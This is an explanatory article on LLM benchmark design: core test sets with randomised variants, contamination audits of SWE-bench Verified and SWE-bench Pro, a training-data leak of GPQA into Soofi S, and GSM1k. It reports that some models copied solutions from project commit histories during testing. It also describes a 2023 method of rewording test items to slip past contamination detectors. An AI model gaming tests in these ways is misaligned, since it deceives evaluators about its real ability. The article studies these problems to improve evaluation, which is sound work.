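# Fixed Core Test Sets with Randomised Variants as a Guard against Overfitting in LLM Evaluation

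## What a core set with random variants is, and how to read the gap

A fixed core test set with randomised variants is a design for testing large language models (LLMs). The evaluator keeps one set of questions unchanged from year to year and adds copies with new names, numbers or wording. Memorising the original answers helps a model little on the copies, so a lower score on the copies suggests memorisation, but doesn't prove it, because the copies can differ from the originals in other ways too.

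### Benchmarks and accuracy

A benchmark is a collection of items, each a test question with its answer key. The evaluator gives the model every item, compares each reply with the key and reports accuracy, the share of items answered correctly. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, has about 16,000 multiple-choice items in 57 subjects. Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark* explains that a program can mark them by matching strings of text. Much of the research on variants builds on GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school arithmetic problems told as short stories, where the evaluator checks only the final number.

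Benchmarks normally keep their questions fixed because, if two models answer different questions, a difference in their scores may come from the questions. This also applies when comparing a new model with an old one. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that constantly updating a benchmark removes the consistent baseline for tracking progress. But scores on fixed questions become less reliable over time. Copies of the questions get into training data (contamination), and developers repeatedly choose between models or methods by their results on the same test, which can inflate scores even if no item has leaked (adaptive overfitting).

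It can also be unclear what a score on fixed questions measures. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", performance across the wider universe of similar questions. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy also include the uncertainty from which questions ended up in the benchmark.

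### Templates, seeds and snapshots

Take an invented word problem:

> Mara has 48 jars of honey and packs them into boxes of 6. She sells 3 of the boxes. How many boxes are left?

Suppose the core set, the fixed questions that every model answers, includes a question about how many boxes are left when someone packs 48 jars into boxes of 6 and sells 3 boxes. The answer is 48 ÷ 6 − 3 = 5. To turn this question into a template, the test's author replaces the specific details with blanks, so that someone packs *n* jars into boxes of *k* and sells *m* boxes. The template also needs rules for filling the blanks and a procedure that computes the answer, here *n* ÷ *k* − *m*.

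Drawing all three numbers freely would not do. With 50 jars and boxes of 6, the division gives eight and a third. The author can avoid this by working backwards: draw the box size *k* (from 4 to 9) and the number of full boxes *b* (from 5 to 12), then set *n* = *k* × *b*. The answer is now *b* − *m*, which is always a whole number, and a further rule that *m* must be at least 1 and smaller than *b* keeps it above zero. Suppose the next draw gives *k* = 7, *b* = 12 and *m* = 4:

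> Tomas has 84 jars of honey and packs them into boxes of 7. He sells 4 of the boxes. How many boxes are left?

Now 84 ÷ 7 − 4 = 8. The new item is a variant of the core item. (The pronoun has to change with the name, which is the sort of detail that a careless template gets wrong.)

A computer makes random choices with a generator that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed always gives the same choices, so anyone who has the template, the generator and the seed can rebuild the same items. A snapshot is a set of variants generated with one seed for each template. With 500 templates, an evaluator can produce a snapshot of 500 items this month and a fresh one next month.

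Writing the rules by hand is slow. In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) use a language model to extract a formula from each problem, along with constraints such as "must stay an integer" or "must stay positive". They keep the formula only if it gives the original answer for the original numbers. The language model then proposes new numbers, and they compute the new answer from the formula rather than asking the language model for it.

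*Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys the general move from static to dynamic evaluation and treats templates as part of it. A static benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and expected outputs with a scoring function. A dynamic benchmark adds a transformation that produces a new version of the set each time. The core-and-variants design combines the two by keeping the static set in use alongside the variants.

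### Three numbers and what each is for

The evaluator reports accuracy on the core, accuracy on the variants, and the core-variant gap, which is the first minus the second. Core accuracy allows comparison with other models, including those tested years ago. Variant accuracy estimates how well the model handles problems of this sort when it cannot have seen the exact question. This is closer to generalized accuracy, but only for problems similar to the templates, since filling in the honey problem a hundred different ways still tests only one kind of problem. The gap helps the evaluator judge how far to trust the core score.

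MaxxBench, for example, alters the requirements or the starting code of 89 programming tasks from an existing benchmark, DeepSWE. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a rerun of both versions with two models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper interprets these gaps of 13.3 and 15.8 percentage points as a sign that the models may have overfitted to the familiar tasks. But the changed requirements could also be harder, and the gaps alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

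### What the gap is made of

The observed gap is a sum of four parts:

> gap = inflation + difficulty shift + faulty variants + sampling error

**Inflation**, which the evaluator wants to measure, is the extra accuracy on the core that a model gains from exposure, through contamination or adaptive overfitting. The gap includes only the inflation that does not carry over to the variants, and some of it probably does carry over. *DVD* (2026) describes models that trained only on reworded versions of benchmark items and still scored much higher on the benchmark. If exposure to the core also helps on the variants, both scores rise and the gap understates the inflation. An extreme case is template-level learning, where a model has learned the solution pattern that all variants of a template share, so fresh variants no longer test anything new.

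**Difficulty shift** means that the variants are harder or easier than the core for a model that has never seen the core. With wider ranges, the honey template will produce problems such as 6,348 jars in boxes of 69. The procedure is the same and the answer key is correct, but the division is harder. Chen and colleagues list stable complexity among their criteria for a good dynamic benchmark and measure it by the variance in complexity across versions. That measure would miss a uniform shift, because if every version is harder than the core by the same amount, the variance is zero but the gap is still there.

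**Faulty variants** have a wrong answer key or a question without a proper answer, so a model that reasons correctly loses the mark. Barker and colleagues describe a problem about chairs in which the number in "a capacity of two people each" appears again in "the rest each had two people". If a variant changes the number in only one place, the text no longer matches the recomputed answer. Core items have faults too (Wolfe cites an estimate of 6.49% of questions for MMLU), so faults affect the gap only through the difference in marks lost to them between the two sets.

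**Sampling error** can raise or lower the gap by chance. For a model that scores 80% on 500 items, the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 points either way. For one that scores 75.8% on 89 items, it would be about nine points with a single attempt per task, although repeating attempts and pairing each task with its altered version reduce the error on the gap. Averaging over many snapshots reduces the error from the choice of fillings, but not from the choice of templates.

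Here is how the sum can work out. A model answers 430 of 500 core items correctly (86%) and 400 of 500 variants (80%), a gap of six points. Suppose, as nobody could in practice, that all the causes are known:

- Without any exposure to the core, the same model would have scored 84% on it. Inflation is two points.
- The variants use slightly larger numbers, which would bring the unexposed model down to 82%. Difficulty shift is two points.
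- Five variants that the model solved correctly have a wrong key, which leaves 81%. Faulty variants account for one point.
- This snapshot happened to suit the model badly, and it scored 80%. Sampling error is the last point.

Attributing the whole gap to memorisation would overstate its effect threefold. The gap can also understate that effect. If the variants had been two points easier than the core instead of two points harder, the gap would have been two points, and with a luckier draw it could have disappeared even though memorisation inflated the core score just as much as before.

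An earlier form of this sum comes from image recognition. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two much-used image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by repeating the original collection process as closely as they could. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 points on the first and 11 to 14 on the second. Writing *L* for an error rate, *S* and *S′* for the old and new test sets, and *D* and *D′* for the populations of images behind them, they split the difference as follows:

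> *L*(*S*) − *L*(*S′*) = [*L*(*S*) − *L*(*D*)] + [*L*(*D*) − *L*(*D′*)] + [*L*(*D′*) − *L*(*S′*)]

The first bracket is the effect of adapting models to the old test, the second is the systematic difference between the two populations, and the third is sampling error in the new test. The equation uses error rather than accuracy, so a drop in accuracy makes the left side negative. Faulty items would fall under the second bracket, but they should have their own term because a test's author can find and remove them but has to estimate difficulty.

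Recht and colleagues saw no clear way to separate the first two brackets for a single model, so they tested many. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning on the same test, so if tuning had caused the drop, they should have dropped most. Instead, they dropped less. On CIFAR-10 the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while the much weaker cudaconvnet fell from 88.5% to 77.5%. When the new ImageNet set contained only the easiest candidate images, models scored almost exactly what they had on the original. This is good evidence that slightly harder images, rather than overfitting, produced most of the gap. The finding applies only partly to LLMs, because an LLM may have trained on the test items themselves, and contamination can affect one model and not another. Comparing models is still useful for LLMs, since a difficulty shift should show up even in a model that has never seen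 the core, while inflation should not.

The gap is also a net figure, so it can be near zero even when many individual results change. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) reworded problems from three benchmarks without changing the answers, then counted changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Mistral-7B, a small open model, got 48.4% of 500 GSM8K problems right in the original wording. It was right on the original and wrong on at least one rewording for 45.6% of all the problems, and wrong on the original and right on at least one rewording for 42.8%. The two figures differ by less than three points. Both are large partly because each problem had many rewordings (about 20 on average across the benchmarks), and a change on any one of them counted. Testing a single rewording of each problem would show far fewer changes.

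Some studies measure changes in only one direction. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) defines a "flip" as a correct answer on the original and a wrong one on the variant, which leaves out the reverse case. Barker and colleagues built variants only from items that one model, GPT-OSS-120B, had already answered correctly, so that model's score could not rise. Their conditional drops of 12 to 26 points on GSM8K are therefore not comparable with an ordinary core-variant gap.

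### Kinds of variant

Variants differ in what they change and, more to the point, in what they hold constant.

| Change | What stays the same | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Numbers, relations, sentence structure | Unchanged |
| Numbers | The solution procedure | Recomputed |
| Wording | Meaning and quantities | Unchanged |
| Added clause | The original facts; the procedure too, if the clause is irrelevant | Unchanged or recomputed |
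| Wholly new item | Topic, format and intended difficulty | New |

Changing only the names is the mildest variation. It should hardly alter the difficulty, but it leaves most of the text in place, including the numbers, so the model may still be able to use a memorised answer.

The main advantage of changing the numbers in a question is that the old answer becomes wrong. In an example from Barker and colleagues, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. In the variant, she sells to 30 friends and then "a fifth as many", for a total of 36. They class this as a change of numbers, but their taxonomy has a separate family for changed relations, which includes changing "half" to "third". The boundary between the two is therefore not sharp, and a fifth may well be harder to handle than a half.

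*Brittlebench* (2026) offers a workable test for rewording: the change must not alter the expected answer or remove information needed to reach it. A reworded question that passes may still be harder or easier than the original. Across the models and benchmarks that Thakur and colleagues tried, adding whitespace made 11.7% of previously correct answers wrong, and splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions made 48.9% wrong. Language models did the checking and marking in that work, without human validation, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

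An added clause may or may not change the answer. "Two of the boxes are blue" leaves Mara's answer at 5 and tests whether the model can ignore an irrelevant detail. "She then fills two more boxes" changes the answer to 7 and adds a step, so the variant is a different and slightly longer problem.

Recalling a particular question helps a model least on a wholly new item written to resemble the core. Such an item is also the least certain to be as difficult as the core items, because it shares no formula or text with any of them. Recht and colleagues followed the original collection procedure, including the labelling instructions, but their new images were still harder.

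## How a fixed test gets overfitted: SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond

Contamination and adaptive overfitting can both make a score on a fixed test overstate a model's real ability. Keeping the questions secret helps against contamination, but it does nothing against adaptive overfitting if the developer can keep submitting versions of a model and choosing the one that scores best.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

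In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test it had put together eighteen months earlier. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that many of the tests rejected correct work and that models had seen some of the solutions in training. The defective tests lower scores, while the leaked solutions raise them by helping models pass tasks they might not have solved on their own.

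Each SWE-bench Verified task comes from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the request and the code from before the project's developers addressed it, and must write the change. Hidden tests then check that the change works and that nothing else has broken. The original SWE-bench (2023) had many vague tasks and unfair tests, so OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. By early 2026 progress on these 500 had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

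To find out why, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers looked at each. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, which is 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks, the tests insisted on some detail of the implementation that the description never mentioned. One task asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails.
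- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that was not part of the task. One of these comes from a change to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three separate problems. The task describes one of them, and the tests cover all three.
- The other seven had assorted faults.

The 82 tasks are 59.4% of those that were hard for o3, but 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If a model could not legitimately pass any of the 82, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already close to that.

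OpenAI first saw signs of leakage in tasks like these. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, has hidden tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1. Passing the defective test therefore suggests leakage, because a model without information about the real fix is unlikely to guess the right name. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points on a 500-task test. However, GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them by guessing well, and a human Django expert might also remember the release notes.

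OpenAI then checked systematically for contamination. It gave GPT-5 each task's ID, description, reference fix and tests. GPT-5 then questioned another model for up to 15 turns, varying its approach, to draw out anything that model had memorised about the task. The models tested were Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and the chat version of GPT-5.2. A judge model graded the replies for contamination, from "none" to "strong", and another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

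All three models could reproduce details of some tasks. GPT-5.2, given a fragment of one sentence, named the file and method to change and gave the exact condition the fix added. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment from the astronomy library Astropy and the lines beneath it. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task ID, returned the substance of the task description and the complete fix.

The Gemini example is stronger evidence than the Claude Opus 4.5 example. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted lines that the fix deleted, so it could have learned them from Astropy's earlier public code without seeing the fix. Gemini may have learned the fix from GitHub rather than from a copy of the benchmark, because a task ID contains the project's name and the number of the change on GitHub. This makes no difference to the score, since the model had seen the answer either way.

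The audit is good evidence of leakage, but OpenAI did not publish how many of the 500 tasks showed strong contamination or how much the leaks raised anyone's score. A model that recites a fix after persistent questioning might have solved the task even without remembering the fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* also pointed to a possible strategic motive, since contamination can make rivals look better than they are, though OpenAI included its own model among the contaminated ones.

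### The successor had broken tasks too

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, made by Scale AI. Its public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). OpenAI had tested it for leaks and found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

Five months later OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each. This process found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). The reviewers found the faults already known from SWE-bench Verified, as well as misleading prompts and tests that an incomplete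 fix could pass.

Meanwhile, the best score had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% is about 587 tasks passed, but only 531 tasks were sound by the agents' count and 482 by the engineers'. The top model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the first count, or 105 by the second. Thin tests can account for some of these passes. They were the main fault in about 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark) according to the agents' review, and about 69 (9.4%) according to the engineers. That leaves at least 26 passes by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers', on tasks that were broken in some other way, where the model had to infer, guess or remember what the tests required.

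Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, collected footnotes in which developers admit signs of memorisation. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it noted beside its SWE-bench Pro score that labs had seen evidence of memorisation, and Anthropic wrote of Claude Opus 4.7 that its screens had flagged a subset of the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis dropped the test because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which is cheating during the test and unrelated to training. Ganhotra also objects that OpenAI released no task-by-task labels from either audit, without which nobody else can recompute the scores on the sound tasks alone.

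### GPQA Diamond in the training data of Soofi S

For the coding tests, outsiders have to infer what the models trained on. In July 2026 they could check one model directly, because a German consortium had released Soofi S, an open model with about 30 billion parameters, together with much of its training data. Members of the public went through one of the datasets, QA-base, and found reworded questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Some were from GPQA Diamond, the subset of 198 questions on which developers usually report scores.

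The developers confirmed the finding and explained it in a revised version of their report, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*. QA-base was supposed to contain English and German rewordings of the training questions from 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no training questions, but its whole test set has the default label "train" on the dataset platform Hugging Face, so the developers' software, which selected data by label, included it. The same mistake let in three other benchmarks, TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks, none of which the team had used to evaluate the model.

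The team tracked the scores during training, but nobody noticed the leak. The developers concede that a slow leak of this kind looks just like learning. GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4% over the later part of training, which is 22 more questions right out of 198. Other tests improved by similar amounts. MMLU's science and mathematics subjects gained 9.0 points, and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, gained 18.3.

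No one has published a training run of Soofi S without the leaked questions, but comparing it with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture and different training data, gives a rough idea of how much the leak inflated its score. The consortium originally claimed a lead of 9.6 points over Nemotron on GPQA Diamond, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026). On comparable tests the two models are nearly level. Soofi S leads by 1.1 points on MMLU's science and mathematics subjects and by 1.2 on ARC-Challenge, a school science test, and trails by 0.2 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Its claimed lead on GPQA Diamond is far larger, which suggests that the leak produced much of it. Chance could also have contributed, because with 198 questions the standard error of a difference between two models is about five points if their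 errors are independent.

The consortium replied, correctly, that the affected data was a tiny fraction of the total. But QA-base as a whole made up about 0.05% of the data for its training stage, and 0.05% of 6.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) is about three billion, enough to hold a great many rewordings of 198 questions. How often a question appears in the training data matters more than how much other text surrounds it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, trained small models on web text mixed with varying numbers of copies of a mathematics test, and performance improved with contamination.

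Nicolas Flores-Herr of Fraunhofer IAIS, one of the institutes involved, took the incident as evidence that openness works, which seems fair. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that most developers publish no figures on how much test material is in their training data, and outsiders cannot measure it without the data. If Soofi S had been a closed model, the 9.6-point lead would probably still stand. The consortium also said that one of its members, the company Ellamind, had confirmed the model's results on withheld test data, but Ellamind is not a neutral party because it helped build the model.

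Droste and colleagues removed GPQA from all their tables, recalculated the averages for all 16 models and took the affected questions out of QA-base. They now check each dataset against a list of approved training sets, which would have caught this mistake. They also screen the training data for runs of words that match test items, but this screening would probably have missed the mistake, for a reason that researchers demonstrated in 2023.

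### The 2023 experiment with reworded test items

The usual check for contamination looks for n-gram overlap, a run of consecutive words that appears in both a test item and the training data. For GPT-3, OpenAI used runs of 13 words. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tried to get past such checks by having a strong language model reword each test item, and reword it again if the check still flagged it. In GSM8K, for instance, "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" became "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day", with the numbers and the answer unchanged.

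They then trained models with 13 billion parameters, small even for 2023, on the reworded test sets and gave them the original tests.

| Test | Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |

GPT-4, then the strongest model available, scored 67.0% on HumanEval. Translation worked nearly as well as rewording. Llama 2 13B scored 80.9% on MMLU after training on the questions and answer options translated into Chinese.

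Because the same model took each test before and after training on the reworded version, almost all of the rise is inflation, which no one can say of the SWE-bench or GPQA scores. But the model trained heavily on the reworded tests (for MMLU, 16 passes with no other text mixed in), so the figures are closer to a worst case than to the effect of a stray leak. Yang and colleagues also built a better detector, which picks out the training texts closest in meaning to each test item and asks a language model whether they are the same problem. It found overlap with 8 to 18% of HumanEval in two public training datasets. *Soft Contamination* (2026) describes a similar search of the training data of Olmo 3, another fully open model, for exact copies and for duplicates in meaning.

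### How choosing the best version inflates a score

Adaptive overfitting is harder to catch because it leaves no trace in the training data. It is also a normal part of building a model. The Soofi S developers, for example, discarded a final stage of training because it brought no clear improvement on the benchmarks. That was sensible, and a single choice between two versions adds very little luck to the scores, but many such choices add more.

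Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests each on the same 500 items. True accuracy here means the share a version would get right in an endless supply of similar items. On 500 of them, its score has a standard error of

> √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

Some versions will score above 80% and some below, and the developer keeps the top one. If the scores are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution, the chance that one version scores less than *z* standard errors above its true accuracy is Φ(*z*), the normal distribution function. The chance that all 20 do is Φ(*z*)²⁰. This falls to one half at *z* ≈ 1.82, so the best of the 20 is as likely as not to be more than 1.82 standard errors too high. The mean of the maximum is slightly larger, about 1.87 standard errors:

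> 1.87 × 1.79 ≈ 3.3 percentage points.

The developer reports about 83.3% for a model that is no better than the 19 it beat. The inflation grows with the number of versions, but slowly:

| Versions tried | Expected inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 points |
| 5 | 2.1 points |
| 20 | 3.3 points |
| 100 | 4.5 points |
| 1,000 | 5.8 points |

A longer test helps. With 2,000 items the standard error halves, and so does every figure in the table.

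Real versions of a model are not independent, which makes the inflation smaller. Two checkpoints from the same training run get mostly the same items right. If the 500 items happen to suit one of them, they probably suit the other, and luck that all the versions share gives the developer nothing to choose between. Only the luck peculiar to each version can decide the winner. If every pair of scores has correlation *ρ*, the expected inflation becomes

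> √(1 − *ρ*) × 1.87 × standard error.

The inflation is 2.4 points at a correlation of 0.5 and 1.1 points at 0.9. If the versions were identical (*ρ* = 1), there would be no inflation.

Versions also differ in real ability, so choosing by score tends to select a better version even though it inflates the winning score. If the scores are again independent and true accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.8 points across versions, the same as the noise, the winner's score will be about 2.4 points too high. The winner will also be about 2.4 points more accurate than the average version.

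The winner in the first example would on average fall back to 80% on 500 completely new items, but it might fall less on variants of the old ones. Variants contain the same kinds of problem as the original items, so if the winner was lucky that the test included several kinds it was good at, it would keep that advantage. The gap between core and variant scores reveals only the luck that depended on the exact names, numbers or wording.

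SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks and its best scores were near 80%, so the standard error in the example roughly applies to it. A lead of one or two points could easily be luck, with or without selection. The number of versions each developer tried before publishing a score is not public.

### Rankings can survive when scores do not

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, accepts much of the criticism of them. In a Quanta Magazine interview, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", and the magazine sums up his view as broken but fixable. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) sets out the critics' argument that researchers overfit to static tests, so scores misrepresent what models can do. Hardt responds that benchmarks can still rank models correctly.

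The main evidence is historical and comes from image recognition. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests in 2019, every model's accuracy fell, but the order of the models largely held. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on many other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different from it as they could make it. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on ImageNot from scratch, the ranking was the same.

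Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* distinguishes between using a benchmark as a compass, which only has to rank models correctly, and as a certificate, which has to give an accurate score. Defenders of benchmarks have the compass in mind, while critics attack the certificate. A developer choosing between two training methods needs a compass, but a hospital that wants to know how often a model will be wrong needs a certificate. An inflated score is of little use to the hospital, even if the ranking is perfect.

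The ImageNet result is less certain to hold for LLMs. On ImageNot, every design learned from the same training images. LLM developers each choose their own training data, so a leak can raise one model's score without raising its rivals' scores. That probably happened with Soofi S and Nemotron 3 Nano, and in the 2023 experiment it put a 13-billion-parameter model above GPT-4. Rankings stay accurate when score inflation is similar for all the models, or small compared with the real differences between them. Selection by score may often meet that condition, since every serious developer does it, but contamination may not.

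### Saturation is a different problem

A benchmark can also stop being useful through saturation, when the best models all get about the same score. This can happen without overfitting, because the models have learned to do the task. Overfitting doesn't require high scores. Soofi S's score on GPQA Diamond was contaminated even though it was only 43.4%.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 benchmarks. They took the best score *s*₁ and the fifth-best *s*₅ on each and computed an index

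> *S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE,

with SE standing for the standard error of the difference. The index is near 1 when the top five models are too close to tell apart. By this measure 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7.

That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. To stop the largest benchmarks from dominating, they divide by the square root of the number of items where the usual formula divides by the number itself. For a 500-item test on which the best model scores 80% and the fifth-best 77%, their formula gives an index of 0.94, which they class as very high saturation. The usual formula gives 0.26, which they class as low. They found that the order of the benchmarks hardly changes between the two formulas, but only 18.3% of benchmarks stay in the same class. The order is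 therefore more trustworthy than the count of 29. Their finding that longer tests saturate less also comes partly from the formula, because more items mean a smaller standard error and so a lower index.

Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that keeping test data private protects a benchmark from saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out even a sizeable benefit. Even a stronger result would be little evidence about contamination. If models really are getting better at a task, their scores will cluster near the top of a private test as well as a public one, and all of those scores may reflect real ability.

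The same goes for templates. The 14 benchmarks built from templates were not significantly more or less saturated than the other 46 (*p* = 0.10). This is not surprising, because new numbers make an old answer useless without making the problem harder. A model that can reliably divide jars into boxes will get full marks on every snapshot.

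## GSM1k: a newly written twin of a public test

OpenAI published GSM8K in 2021, and it is the core set in several of the best-known experiments with variants. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems. They need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In a typical problem, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the solver must work out how many pages he writes in a year (3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624).

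By mid-2024 developers were reporting scores above 95% on GSM8K, and many researchers suspected that its test problems had leaked into training data. To investigate, Scale AI, a data-labelling company, paid people to write a second test as much like the original as possible. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da et al., 2024) describes the new set, GSM1k, and compares the scores of 63 models on the two tests.

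### Writing and matching the problems

Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, and had to invent a new problem with that number of steps. Writers could not paraphrase the examples or use a chatbot. In one of the new problems, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants to make $24 by selling them, so the price has to reach $44.

The writers produced 2,108 problems. Reviewers checked them, and other annotators then solved each one without seeing the intended answer. Scale AI discarded every problem on which the two answers differed, which left 1,419, and a final audit reduced the set to 1,375. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8K's, and large numbers are harder for language models. Zhang and colleagues therefore removed another 170 problems to bring the two distributions of answer sizes together, leaving 1,205.

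OpenAI's contractors had also solved GSM8K's problems a second time, and OpenAI corrected or dropped those with conflicting answers. But according to the dataset card on Hugging Face, a further check of a small sample found disagreement on 1.7% of problems, so some faulty items remain in the core set. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* that label errors are common in popular benchmarks, and their work led to a corrected test set, GSM8K-Platinum. If GSM1k has fewer faults than GSM8K, the score gap slightly understates inflation.

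### Checking that the two sets are equally hard

Zhang and colleagues matched the number of solution steps only roughly, because they estimated it by counting the calculator annotations in GSM8K's solutions, which are not consistently formatted. They therefore ran three further checks.

In the first, 14 people who had not written any of the problems solved as many as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new set may be slightly easier. But with so few people, the 95% interval for the difference is wide. If the two averages are independent, it runs from about half a problem fewer on GSM1k to one more.

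The second was an odd-one-out test. Annotators saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, and correctly picked out the new one in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts. Guessing would give 20%. The result is about 1.6 standard errors above that, so the annotators may have noticed a slight difference.

For the third check, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, and found almost no difference between their scores on the two sets. This is in principle the best of the three checks, but the largest GPT-2 answered 0.9% of GSM8K correctly and 0.7% of GSM1k. A model that fails nearly everything would do about as badly on a much harder test. *Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner and colleagues, 2024) compares this to giving a primary-school pupil two mathematics exams, on which the pupil might get the same mark even though one includes university material.

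### Which models dropped

Each prompt contained five worked examples from GSM8K's training set followed by the question, and a program compared the last number in the model's reply with the answer key. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second prompt, whose examples did not come from GSM8K. The table shows nine of the 63 models, with gaps in percentage points calculated from unrounded scores.

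| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap | Gap with second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.2% | 54.4% | 0.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 | −1.7 |
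| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B-RL | 18.7% | 21.7% | −3.1 | 6.4 |

With the standard prompt, 52 of the 63 models did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, by up to 8 points. (The 13-point figure quoted in a Scale AI summary and by Haimes and colleagues comes from an earlier version of the paper.) The drops were most consistent in Microsoft's Phi family and in the Mistral family, where every model except Mistral Large scored lower on GSM1k. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models either lost less than a point or gained.

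A difference in difficulty between the two tests cannot easily explain this pattern. Phi-2 and Llama 2 70B score nearly the same on GSM8K, so harder problems should have lowered their scores about equally, yet Phi-2 fell by 6.3 points and Llama 2 70B by 0.8. That pair alone could be due to chance, but several other models whose scores did not drop are no stronger than models whose scores dropped a lot.

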